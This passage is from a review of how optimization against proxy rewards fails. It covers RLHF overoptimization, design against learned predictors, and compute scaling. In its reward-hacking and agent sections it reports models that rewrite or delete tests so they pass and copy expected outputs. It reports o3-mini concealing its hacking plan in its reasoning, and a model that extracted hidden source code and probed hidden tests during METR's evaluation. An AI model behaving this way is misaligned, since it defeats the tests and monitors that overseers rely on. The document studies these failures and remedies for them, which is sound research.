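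Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption. It divides the outcomes into known groups, called cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little in the grid example. If similar outcomes are equally attainable in every environment, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the factor stays in the millions or billions.

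The argument depends heavily on that step. Suppose instead that a cell holds a million outcomes, each with its own independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The cell is then within reach about one time in a thousand, and the bound falls from 9 billion bits to 9,000. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the paper doesn't measure where. If even one cell is within reach in every environment, the bound is just 9 bits. An obvious candidate is the cell in which the agent shuts itself down and people run the grid as before, although an objective that led there would be useless as well as safe.

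Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. In practice it usually gives designers some, since familiar outcomes tend to be both easy to reach and acceptable. The theorems show that, under their stated conditions, a capable agent can do far worse than an incompetent one with the same objective, but they establish much less about how many bits a real objective would need.

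Marklund and colleagues point out that the fixed objective is a further restriction. A designer who watches the agent can correct the proxy, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open how much this would help, and whether the results apply to systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, which may not be maximizing anything when they are used.

### Limited optimization

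Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", uses the same kind of gradual optimizer as Cross and colleagues. The options are policies, each policy's score is its expected proxy score, and λ is the optimization pressure. The optimizer starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the policies in the starting mix sometimes differ in true value.

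The proof uses a proxy built by multiplying the true reward by a small number and adding independent normal noise to every outcome. As pressure increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate equal to that small number times the average variance in true value among the starting policies, so a small enough amount of pressure must help. The result is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that some suitable proxy exists, not that a developer's proxy is suitable. A proxy that favors bad policies from the start would do harm at any small pressure. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny, and the proof doesn't give the pressure at which the gain turns into a loss.

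Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, center their argument on that unknown turning point. They rely on others' mathematical results, including those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the objective. Maier and colleagues add a benign case, in which the objective has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful.

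They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true objective. They also argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

The case for a limit is stronger than the case for that default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They expect the strong form because errors can grow in any of the many directions a proxy leaves unconstrained. That makes large errors possible, but it doesn't establish how heavy the tails are. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

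Developers may also be able to find the turning point as they optimize, even if they can't calculate it beforehand. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimizing one proxy and using another, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. For example, people could rate samples of a system's work during training and stop training when the ratings fall. This should work when true value declines gradually and the second measure remains accurate for the unusual options the search finds. It gives little protection against a sudden change of regime, where the first bad result may already be too harmful to accept.

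## Training as the source of pressure

The last phase of a language model's training usually optimizes it against a reward model. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a policy that can already answer requests. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes one round of RLHF in three steps.

1. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people say which answer they prefer.
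2. Developers fit a reward model, R, to these judgments. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))). If A leads by one point, people prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by three points, 95 percent.
3. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the answer's density ratio, which holds the policy near its starting point.

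In step 1, people judge only answers that the starting policy wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike any that people compared. Suppose the starting policy writes between 50 and 200 words, and people prefer its longer answers because they explain more. A reward model that scores answers only by length will agree with people about most pairs. Training then raises the score by making answers longer, until the policy writes a thousand words in reply to a yes-or-no question. Nobody compared answers of that length, so the data could not have corrected the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some of their optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

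### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure when further optimization starts to do harm. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead and treated its score as the true objective. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

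Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and set the gold score at zero for the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

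Once the peak is known, each formula determines the rest of the curve. The table gives the gold score as a share of its peak.

| Distance d, as a multiple of d at the peak | KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | below zero | 0% |

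For example, if the gold score peaks when choosing the best of 100 answers, the divergence at the peak is about 3.6 nats. According to the formula, the whole gain disappears at four times that divergence, which takes about five million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

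One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so results for a single question can differ a lot from the average curve.

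Independent, normally distributed errors can't cause this decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. This is an interpretation of the fit, since they did not test the causes separately.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so a KL limit in nats that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

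### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, training is a choice from a large collection of possible answers, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p stands for how far judgments about one prompt carry over to others. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the prompt or the true values. The policy's average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its gain in true value over the base policy is then at most

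σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula comes from the entropy inequality. For normally distributed values, K nats of divergence can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the limits of the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy finds the best suitable answer in the data, and the largest of m normal values averages at most σ√(2 ln m). The added 1 allows for a fallback answer of average value.

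Suppose p is 1/1000. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600, and the data ceiling is σ√(2 ln 601), or about 3.6σ. With 3 million comparisons it is about 4.2σ, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 0.6σ. Doubling the original ceiling would take about 65 trillion comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, divergence beyond ln 601, or 6.4 nats, cannot raise the ceiling. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 1,600 candidates. With 3 million comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 candidates.

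Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons, base policy and proxy achieves a gain of similar form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the data term, so the ceiling is not much too high when there is plenty of data. But the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. For p = 1/1000 that means at least 8 million comparisons, so the result does not cover either of the cases just worked.

The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its best policy assigns an average value to every answer outside the data, following Bayes' rule, so allowing more divergence neither helps nor hurts. A real reward model gives unfamiliar answers varying scores, some of them too high, and optimization finds the answers with inflated scores.

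To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to increase the number. For each amount of data, they took the highest average gold score that any setting of the optimizer reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and fitted the curve a + b√(ln M) to these scores. The curve accounted for 97.0 to 99.2 percent of the variation (R²) when the labels had no noise, and 94.7 to 96.3 percent when added noise changed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy without noise, a straight line in M accounted for only 57 percent, and a curve in √M for 80 percent.

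The data clearly show that returns diminish fast, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. This ambiguity is hard to avoid because √(ln M) and ln M are nearly linear in each other over the range tested. The researchers also left the constants a and b free, so the fit tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. They did not estimate p. Both of their optimizers, best-of-n and reweighting answers by e^(k × score), select from what the base policy already writes. The researchers leave tests with policy training and with human judges to future work.

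### Reward hacking in coding and reasoning

Developers often train coding and reasoning models on a reward that a program computes, such as whether the code passes its tests. This removes the learned reward model, but the test result is still a proxy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers build many of these tasks from an old version of a public software project with a known bug, along with tests that fail on that version and pass after the real fix. The policy gets its reward if the tests pass after its changes. It might earn the reward without fixing the bug by deleting the tests or by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the developers prepared the task carelessly, the project's later history may still be in the files, and the policy can copy the real fix. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

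Tests accept wrong solutions fairly often. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4 percent passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report describes. These attempts include honest but incomplete fixes as well as tricks, but training rewards both in the same way.

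*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task to measure hacking exactly. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. An honest policy writes a correct expression, but a policy can also earn the reward by changing the target or making the test always return "True". The training reward depends only on the test, while the researchers check the arithmetic against the original problem.

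The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. One of the two, a model with 3 billion parameters, hacked in about 60 percent of its final answers. The researchers then gave the other models a common kind of preparatory training, using about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2 percent that were hacks o4-mini had produced unprompted. After this preparation, the models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, several started to hack within 100 steps, and one with 7 billion parameters reached a hacking rate of 96 percent. Another model of similar size, Llama3.1-8B, stayed near zero.

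A few examples probably matter so much because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy sometimes produces, and rarer behavior takes more divergence to make common. Raising a behavior from 1.2 percent of answers to 96 percent takes a divergence of about 4.1 nats, while raising it from one in a million takes about 13. Models that had almost never hacked before reinforcement learning probably started between these two rates. Some models also lost ordinary skill, giving up correct solutions as hacking took over.

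The hacking carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model hacked in 3 percent of its passing solutions before any of this training and 38 percent afterwards. It could no longer rewrite the tests there, so it copied expected values from the visible tests into its code. The percentages are approximate because another AI model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

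Larger commercial models hack too, at least when they have no honest way to succeed. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, changes the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so any pass is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues report that leading models reached hacking rates of up to 76 percent on the benchmark's realistic variants. The benchmark does not measure how often those models hack on ordinary tasks, where they can also earn the reward honestly.

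In mathematics, the gap between proxy and objective depends on whether people need only the final answer or also rely on the reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues say that checking the final answer leaves no natural loophole, because the check nearly coincides with the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

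### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop early, using a second measure such as people's ratings to find where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that stopping at half the distance from the starting model to the peak keeps 75 percent of the peak gain with best-of-n and 85 percent with reinforcement learning. Going to twice that distance loses the entire gain with best-of-n and 39 percent of it with reinforcement learning. Stopping too early therefore loses less than stopping too late, which supports a wide safety margin. In their experiments, a KL penalty did no better than early stopping because it only made training settle sooner on the same curve, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

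Developers can also collect fresh judgments on the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculated that if α and β stayed constant, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score. Under the same assumption, k rounds that each stopped at their own peak would gain k times as much as one.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and a policy of about 410 million parameters. Overoptimization fell with each round as the reward models improved. But for most variants the gains shrank after three rounds, so later rounds contributed less than the equal shares the formula assigns them. Training each new reward model on all the judgments so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Every variant still showed a small amount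 of overoptimization after four rounds.

Another remedy is to score answers with several reward models. Averaging their scores reduces the errors that the models do not share. If each model's errors have variance 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. More conservative versions take the lowest score or subtract points when the models disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which conservative scoring substantially reduced overoptimization, especially with noisy labels. Ensembles of reward models trained separately from the start worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Every member still shared some failures, and hacking continued.

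Subtracting points for disagreement is one form of pessimism, the principle that an uncertain score should count for less. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) develops this principle in general terms. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it with a single reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

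On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent accuracy and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty added, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 1.7 to 11.0 percent. But choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1 percent, so a good part of the benefit on those problems apparently came from ignoring a poor reward model and picking typical answers.

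Staying close to familiar answers early in training can also backfire later. Some developers first train a policy on a fixed set of examples, with a strong pull toward a reference policy, and then continue training it against a live reward model. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), when unfamiliar answers drive reward hacking, the conservative first stage can make the hacking worse, although developers have assumed that a stronger pull makes the second stage safer.

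Pessimism and multiple reward models work only if errors come with some sign of uncertainty. A test that a policy has rewritten to return "True" gives no such sign, and running it five times gives the same result. Test hacking therefore needs other remedies, and Khalifa and colleagues compared several on their most susceptible model. Removing the hacked examples before the preparatory training kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and about 78 percent of final answers were correct, the best result of any method. Reducing the reward for detected hacks also worked and let honest performance keep improving. Telling the model in the prompt not to touch the tests suppressed hacking fastest, but correct answers fell to about 40 percent with mild wording and to zero with strict wording.

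Better tests are hard to write. In the audit of coding tasks, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote failed on the correct fix. Training a model on good values first also seems insufficient. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that such character training did not prevent reward hacking in gpt-oss-20b, an open model, once the model trained on coding tasks that it could hack.

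A penalty discourages only the hacks that are detected, and training will favor any hack the detector misses. In *Countdown-Code* every hack requires editing part of the files that an honest solution leaves alone, so a simple comparison of the files finds them all. Detection is harder in larger tasks. Khalifa and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Bowen Baker and others in which o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at first rewrote grading scripts openly. Under stronger optimization pressure it kept hacking at a high rate, but its written reasoning concealed the plan.

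## The system's own search as the source of pressure

Many systems continue to optimize after training by searching every time they run. Such a system can therefore end up in situations that no test included, even if it hasn't changed since it was tested.

### Planning with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose its actions.

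1. Developers record many examples of a state, an action and what happened next.
2. They train a model to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and the action.
3. When the system runs, the planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the model predicts where each one leads and how much reward it earns.
4. The planner carries out the sequence with the highest predicted reward, or takes only its first action and then plans again.

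Suppose a warehouse cart has recorded 10,000 turns around corners with a radius of 2 meters, all at 2 meters per second or less. It never skidded, and faster turns took less time. On this floor the tires can provide a sideways acceleration of about 5 meters per second squared, so the cart will skid above about 3.2 meters per second. A model trained on these turns has no skids in its data, so it predicts that a turn at 6 meters per second will take a third as long as one at 2 meters per second. A planner that minimizes trip time will choose 6 meters per second if the motor allows it.

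Errors also accumulate over a plan. If the predicted reward for each step has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the error in the total over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 5. A planner that compares 1,000 equally good plans of that length will choose one that looks about 16 points better than it is, compared with about 3 points for single-step plans. Planning again after each action helps when an error becomes apparent gradually, but not when the first bad step can't be undone. The cart, for example, may detect the skid as it begins and slow down.

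A planner with an exact model avoids most of this. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, has the rules built in, so it never mispredicts the board that follows a move. It learns only how promising each position is, and deeper search can correct its misjudgments. James Tillman reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, that the program had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute per move in a tournament. It kept improving with far more search than it had in training. Tillman estimates that reaching the same strength without this ability would have made training 10 to 50 times as expensive. Since searching far beyond its training conditions made the program better, the damage in the cart example comes from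 searching over a flawed model.

### Designing against a learned predictor

Engineers who use machine learning to design proteins and materials face the same problem as the cart, but it is easier to measure because each plan is a single object and each outcome is a single number. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so there are about 10^130 possible chains of length 100. Because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, engineers train a predictor on already measured proteins, then search for sequences with a high predicted value.

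Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, use a single variable to show how searching for a model's highest prediction can go wrong. The true function in their example has two peaks, and they trained a small neural network on noisy observations from half of the range. Beyond its data, the network's predictions kept rising while the true value fell rapidly to zero. A search for the highest prediction would therefore choose inputs from a worthless region. A second network trained on the whole range made no error as serious.

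Their remedy starts by fitting a statistical model, called the prior, to the training sequences. The search draws candidates from a distribution that is initially the same as the prior and sets a threshold based on their predicted values. It then refits the distribution to the candidates, giving each one the weight

(chance of beating the threshold) × (probability under the prior ÷ probability under the search distribution),

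and repeats the process. The second factor is the inverse of the density ratio. If the search has made a candidate 1,000 times more likely than it was under the prior, that candidate counts for a thousandth as much, which pulls the search back toward familiar sequences. The same group had left out the prior a year earlier, in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), on the grounds that it might restrict the search unnecessarily. That is a sound reason if the predictor is accurate everywhere.

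To compare search methods, Brookes and colleagues fitted a model to real measurements of a fluorescent protein and treated its output as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest 20 percent and allowed each of eight search methods 10,000 sequences. The three methods that did not use a prior were "clearly led astray". The sequences that the predictor rated highest were actually dimmer than some it had rated lower. The weighted method described above found the brightest proteins.

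### How wrong the predictor becomes

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, measured the error on a superconductor design task. The goal was to find materials with the highest possible critical temperature, below which a superconductor conducts electricity without resistance. They fitted a model to 21,263 known materials and treated its predictions as the true temperatures. To leave room for improvement, they simulated training data that resembled the 80 percent of materials with the lowest critical temperatures. They then trained a group of three neural networks on this data as the predictor.

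Six search methods used predictors trained in this way. For each method, the researchers checked the 20% of its candidates with the highest predictions against the simulated truth. The table gives averages over ten trials, and its last column shows the results when the researchers also retrained the predictor during the search, as explained below.

| Search method | Predictor's typical error on the chosen materials | Median true temperature of the chosen materials | Share that beat the best training example | Share with retraining |
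|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | 7.4 K | 43.4 K | 0.05% | 1.60% |
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 17.2 K | 51.5 K | 0.11% | 3.78% |
| Feedback method | 17.5 K | 49.2 K | 0.14% | 0.86% |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 29.6 K | 57.0 K | 0.11% | 4.4% |
| Cross-entropy method | 148.3 K | 34.5 K | 0.00% | 1.69% |
| Covariance matrix adaptation | 27,493 K | 42.1 K | 0.00% | 0.01% |

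The surface of the sun is about 5,800 K, so an error of 27,493 K means the predictor gave some materials absurd temperatures and the search selected them. A single bad trial could account for much of an average that large. Still, the cross-entropy method's error was also several times the temperatures it was meant to predict. Random draws from the training distribution beat the best training example 0.0059 percent of the time, so the two methods with the largest errors did no better than chance.

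A small prediction error did not guarantee good designs either. Reward-weighted regression had the most accurate predictions but found few improvements, probably because it stayed close to the materials the predictor was trained on. The prior helped less than in the protein test. Conditioning by adaptive sampling had a smaller error than its predecessor, which has no prior, but its median material was worse and its share of improvements was the same. Only its best material was better, at 103.8 K compared with 98.4 K.

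The retraining, which Fannjiang and Listgarten call autofocusing, uses no new measurements. Each round, it weights the training examples in proportion to their density ratio, so those that resemble the materials the search is now considering count more. When the search has moved far away, a few examples can receive almost all the weight. If the weight falls equally on 100 of the 17,015 examples, the predictor in effect learns from only 100. To limit this, the researchers raised each ratio to the power 0.2, so an example with a ratio of 1,000 counted about 4 times as much as one with a ratio of 1.

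Retraining improved the results of all six methods, but even the best beat the best training example less than 5 percent of the time. Retraining also made the predictor less accurate for reward-weighted regression, raising its error from 7.4 K to 12.7 K as the designs improved. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where the system has a fixed record of past behavior and can't collect more, face a similar problem with learned models of the environment, according to the same paper. They too have tried to estimate the model's uncertainty and to limit how far the policy can move.

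### Whether novelty is predictable

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) argue in *Is novelty predictable?* that a search for a property value nobody has seen must leave the training data and enter regions that are "precisely where any learned model is least trustworthy". An engineer who knew where the search would end could train a predictor for that region, but the search can't start without a predictor.

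They add that novelty comes in degrees. Raising a protein's melting point by one degree is a small step, while creating a protein that drives a reaction unlike any known protein's would be what they call radical novelty. They think machine learning may already be close to reliable for modest goals. They also say the problem disappears to the extent that a model captures the true causal mechanism, as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo Zero. Nobody has such a model for most protein properties. Physics-based models should be about equally accurate across all proteins, though learned models may do better near their training data.

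Another approach is to accept that predictions will get worse and estimate by how much. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use the term feedback covariate shift for a distribution shift in which the designer uses the training data to choose the new case, while the true relationship between the sequence and its property stays the same. They extend conformal prediction to this shift. Conformal prediction turns any predictor's past errors into a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. In its simplest form, an engineer takes 99 proteins outside the predictor's training data and sorts the predictor's errors on them by size. The 90th smallest error gives a range that contains a new protein's true value at least 90 percent of the time, if the new protein comes from the same distribution as the 99.

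The extended method weights each known protein and the designed protein by its density ratio. If the designed protein's ratio is more than 11 times the average ratio of the 99 known proteins, it carries more than 10 percent of the total weight, and the 90 percent range includes every possible value. Since the average ratio over the training distribution is 1, an informative range needs at least nine known proteins for each unit of the designed protein's ratio. If the search makes a protein a million times more likely than it was under the training distribution, that means nine million known proteins. With fewer, the guarantee still holds but gives the engineer no information.

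Before that point, an engineer can use the ranges to decide how hard to search. In one comparison in the 2023 review, a search could reach much higher predicted brightness for blue fluorescence than for red, with less uncertainty. One possible reason is that the red measurements were noisier. The guarantee is an average over many draws of training data and designs, so it does not apply to any particular protein. The method also needs the density ratio, and estimates of that ratio become less reliable as the two distributions differ more.

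*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tests related corrections with much more data. The task is to find shells for a gene therapy virus that package its genetic material well, and the predictor was trained on 7,552,729 sequences. The researchers varied the strength of the search from 1 to 7, on a scale similar to the power k of the gradual optimizer. Stronger search gave higher predicted values and moved the designs further from the training data. After the correction, the predicted ranges were still well calibrated, meaning that they contained the actual outcomes about as often as predicted.

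### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, such as a coding assistant that runs programs and reads the results, searches more loosely. It tries an approach, checks whether it worked, and keeps or abandons it. People can make the agent search more by taking more samples, letting it run longer or running more copies in parallel.

Longer and larger runs reach rare situations even without selection. Suppose something happens once in 100,000 steps. A test of 1,000 steps has about a 1 percent chance of showing it, but it will happen ten times on average in a job where 1,000 agents take 1,000 steps each. Selection adds to this if the agents share what they find, because a trick that raises one agent's score can then spread to all of them.

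Tillman asks whether an AI system's results keep improving when it uses more computing power on a task than it did in training. He sets the training limit at N, the amount of compute per task for which tasks using N or less account for 99 percent of all training compute. He calls continued improvement above N compute extrapolation and measures it in two ways. The ceiling is the multiple of N where gains stop, and the slope compares the rate of improvement above N with the rate below it.

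Tillman's clearest example is *The Markovian Thinker*, a 2025 paper by Aghajohari and others, which compared two ways to train a model on competition mathematics. In one, the model could write up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning without a break (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In the other, it wrote 8,000 tokens, kept only the last 4,000 and continued from there, for at most five rounds. When given more tokens at run time, the first model leveled off near its training limit, with a score of about 0.30. The second was still improving at 128,000 tokens, about five times the training limit, with a score of about 0.35. Another paper that Tillman cites increased the token count from 16,000 in training to half a million in use. However, several open models gained nothing from more tokens than they had used in training.

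AI companies do not publish how much compute they spend on each training task, so Tillman's case that commercial models began to extrapolate around the end of 2025 is circumstantial. He cites a programming test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving its work at the end of a billion-token budget. His figures for groups of agents are even rougher. He guesses that OpenAI trained with at most 10 to 100 cooperating agents, and notes that it later used about 10,000 on a mathematical problem about fluid flow. He estimates that around a thousand OpenAI agents cooperated, without anyone intending it, in the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

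Compute extrapolation counts partly against the argument about untested cases. A model that keeps getting better at five or thirty times its training budget is generalizing well, and Tillman treats this as a sign of better learning overall. But these results measure only whether the final answer was right, not how the system otherwise behaves during a run a hundred times longer than any in training.

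Extrapolation makes testing harder. If performance stops improving at the training limit, a tester who spends that much per task has seen roughly the best the system can do. If it keeps improving, the tester can rule out a dangerous ability only up to the test's budget, and a user with more money can get better performance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in a July note that a score at one fixed level of spending is not a satisfactory measure when returns do not level off. It suggested reporting how fast the score rises with spending. For example, if the score grows as the 0.3 power of spending, a hundred times the budget gives about four times the score.

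Spending on a system can rise without the system searching harder. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more to have a person do, and they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. The second is closer to what optimization pressure means here, but a system can still meet more unfamiliar situations in a long run on a large task than in a short one, for the reason given above.

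More search also gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in whatever scores it. While evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

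The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most important long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range where METR's tasks give reliable results. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems on software and research tasks. An evaluator who trusted the test's own score would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times longer than the one from METR's standard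 method.

The result does not show how much of the cheating came from search during the run. The model may have learned in training to look for shortcuts, and METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. But these hidden tests and source files were part of METR's own tasks, so the model had to find the particular flaws while it worked.

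## Users and opponents as the source of pressure

Even if a system does no searching itself, its users can search through its possible answers by choosing what to ask, how often to ask and which answers to keep. Some users want good answers, and others want the system to fail.

### Asking again and tuning the prompt

Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same question. A user who presses it until they like the answer is doing best-of-n by hand, except that they stop at the first answer that seems good enough. As with any best-of-n, ten tries can make an answer at most ten times more likely. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a dark mole by advising a visit to a doctor 95 percent of the time and by calling the mole harmless 5 percent of the time. Someone who hopes for reassurance will get it about 40 percent of the time if they are willing to read up to ten answers,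 and about 64 percent of the time if they will read up to twenty. A tester who asked once per conversation would have estimated the failure rate at 5 percent.

A user who regenerates an answer until they like it is selecting for answers that please them, so the effect on accuracy depends on their judgment. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. If the user likes 60 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the answer they settle on is wrong only 3.6 percent of the time. If they like 20 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones are more flattering, it is wrong 25 percent of the time, and they reach it after only about four tries on average.

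Developers who build products on a language model also search for better instructions to give it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines prompt optimization as the search, by hand or by program, for the prompt that gives a model the lowest error on some task. The model doesn't change, but the tuned prompt affects every answer the product gives afterwards, whereas a regenerated answer affects one user.

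Prompt tuning selects for the score on a particular set of questions, which is often small. Suppose a program compares 50 prompts on 24 questions, and every prompt would get 70 percent right in the long run. Because of the optimizer's curse, the top scorer will get about 89 percent on average, but will still get 70 percent on new questions.

Part of the gain from tuning is usually real. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 runs in which tuning raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Copying the tuning questions into the prompt can't explain much of the difference, since 16 of the study's 19 prompts contained no such text. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. The score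 on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, which was also a smaller gain than on the tuning tasks. The paper attributes the gap to selection by a noisy judge on a small sample.

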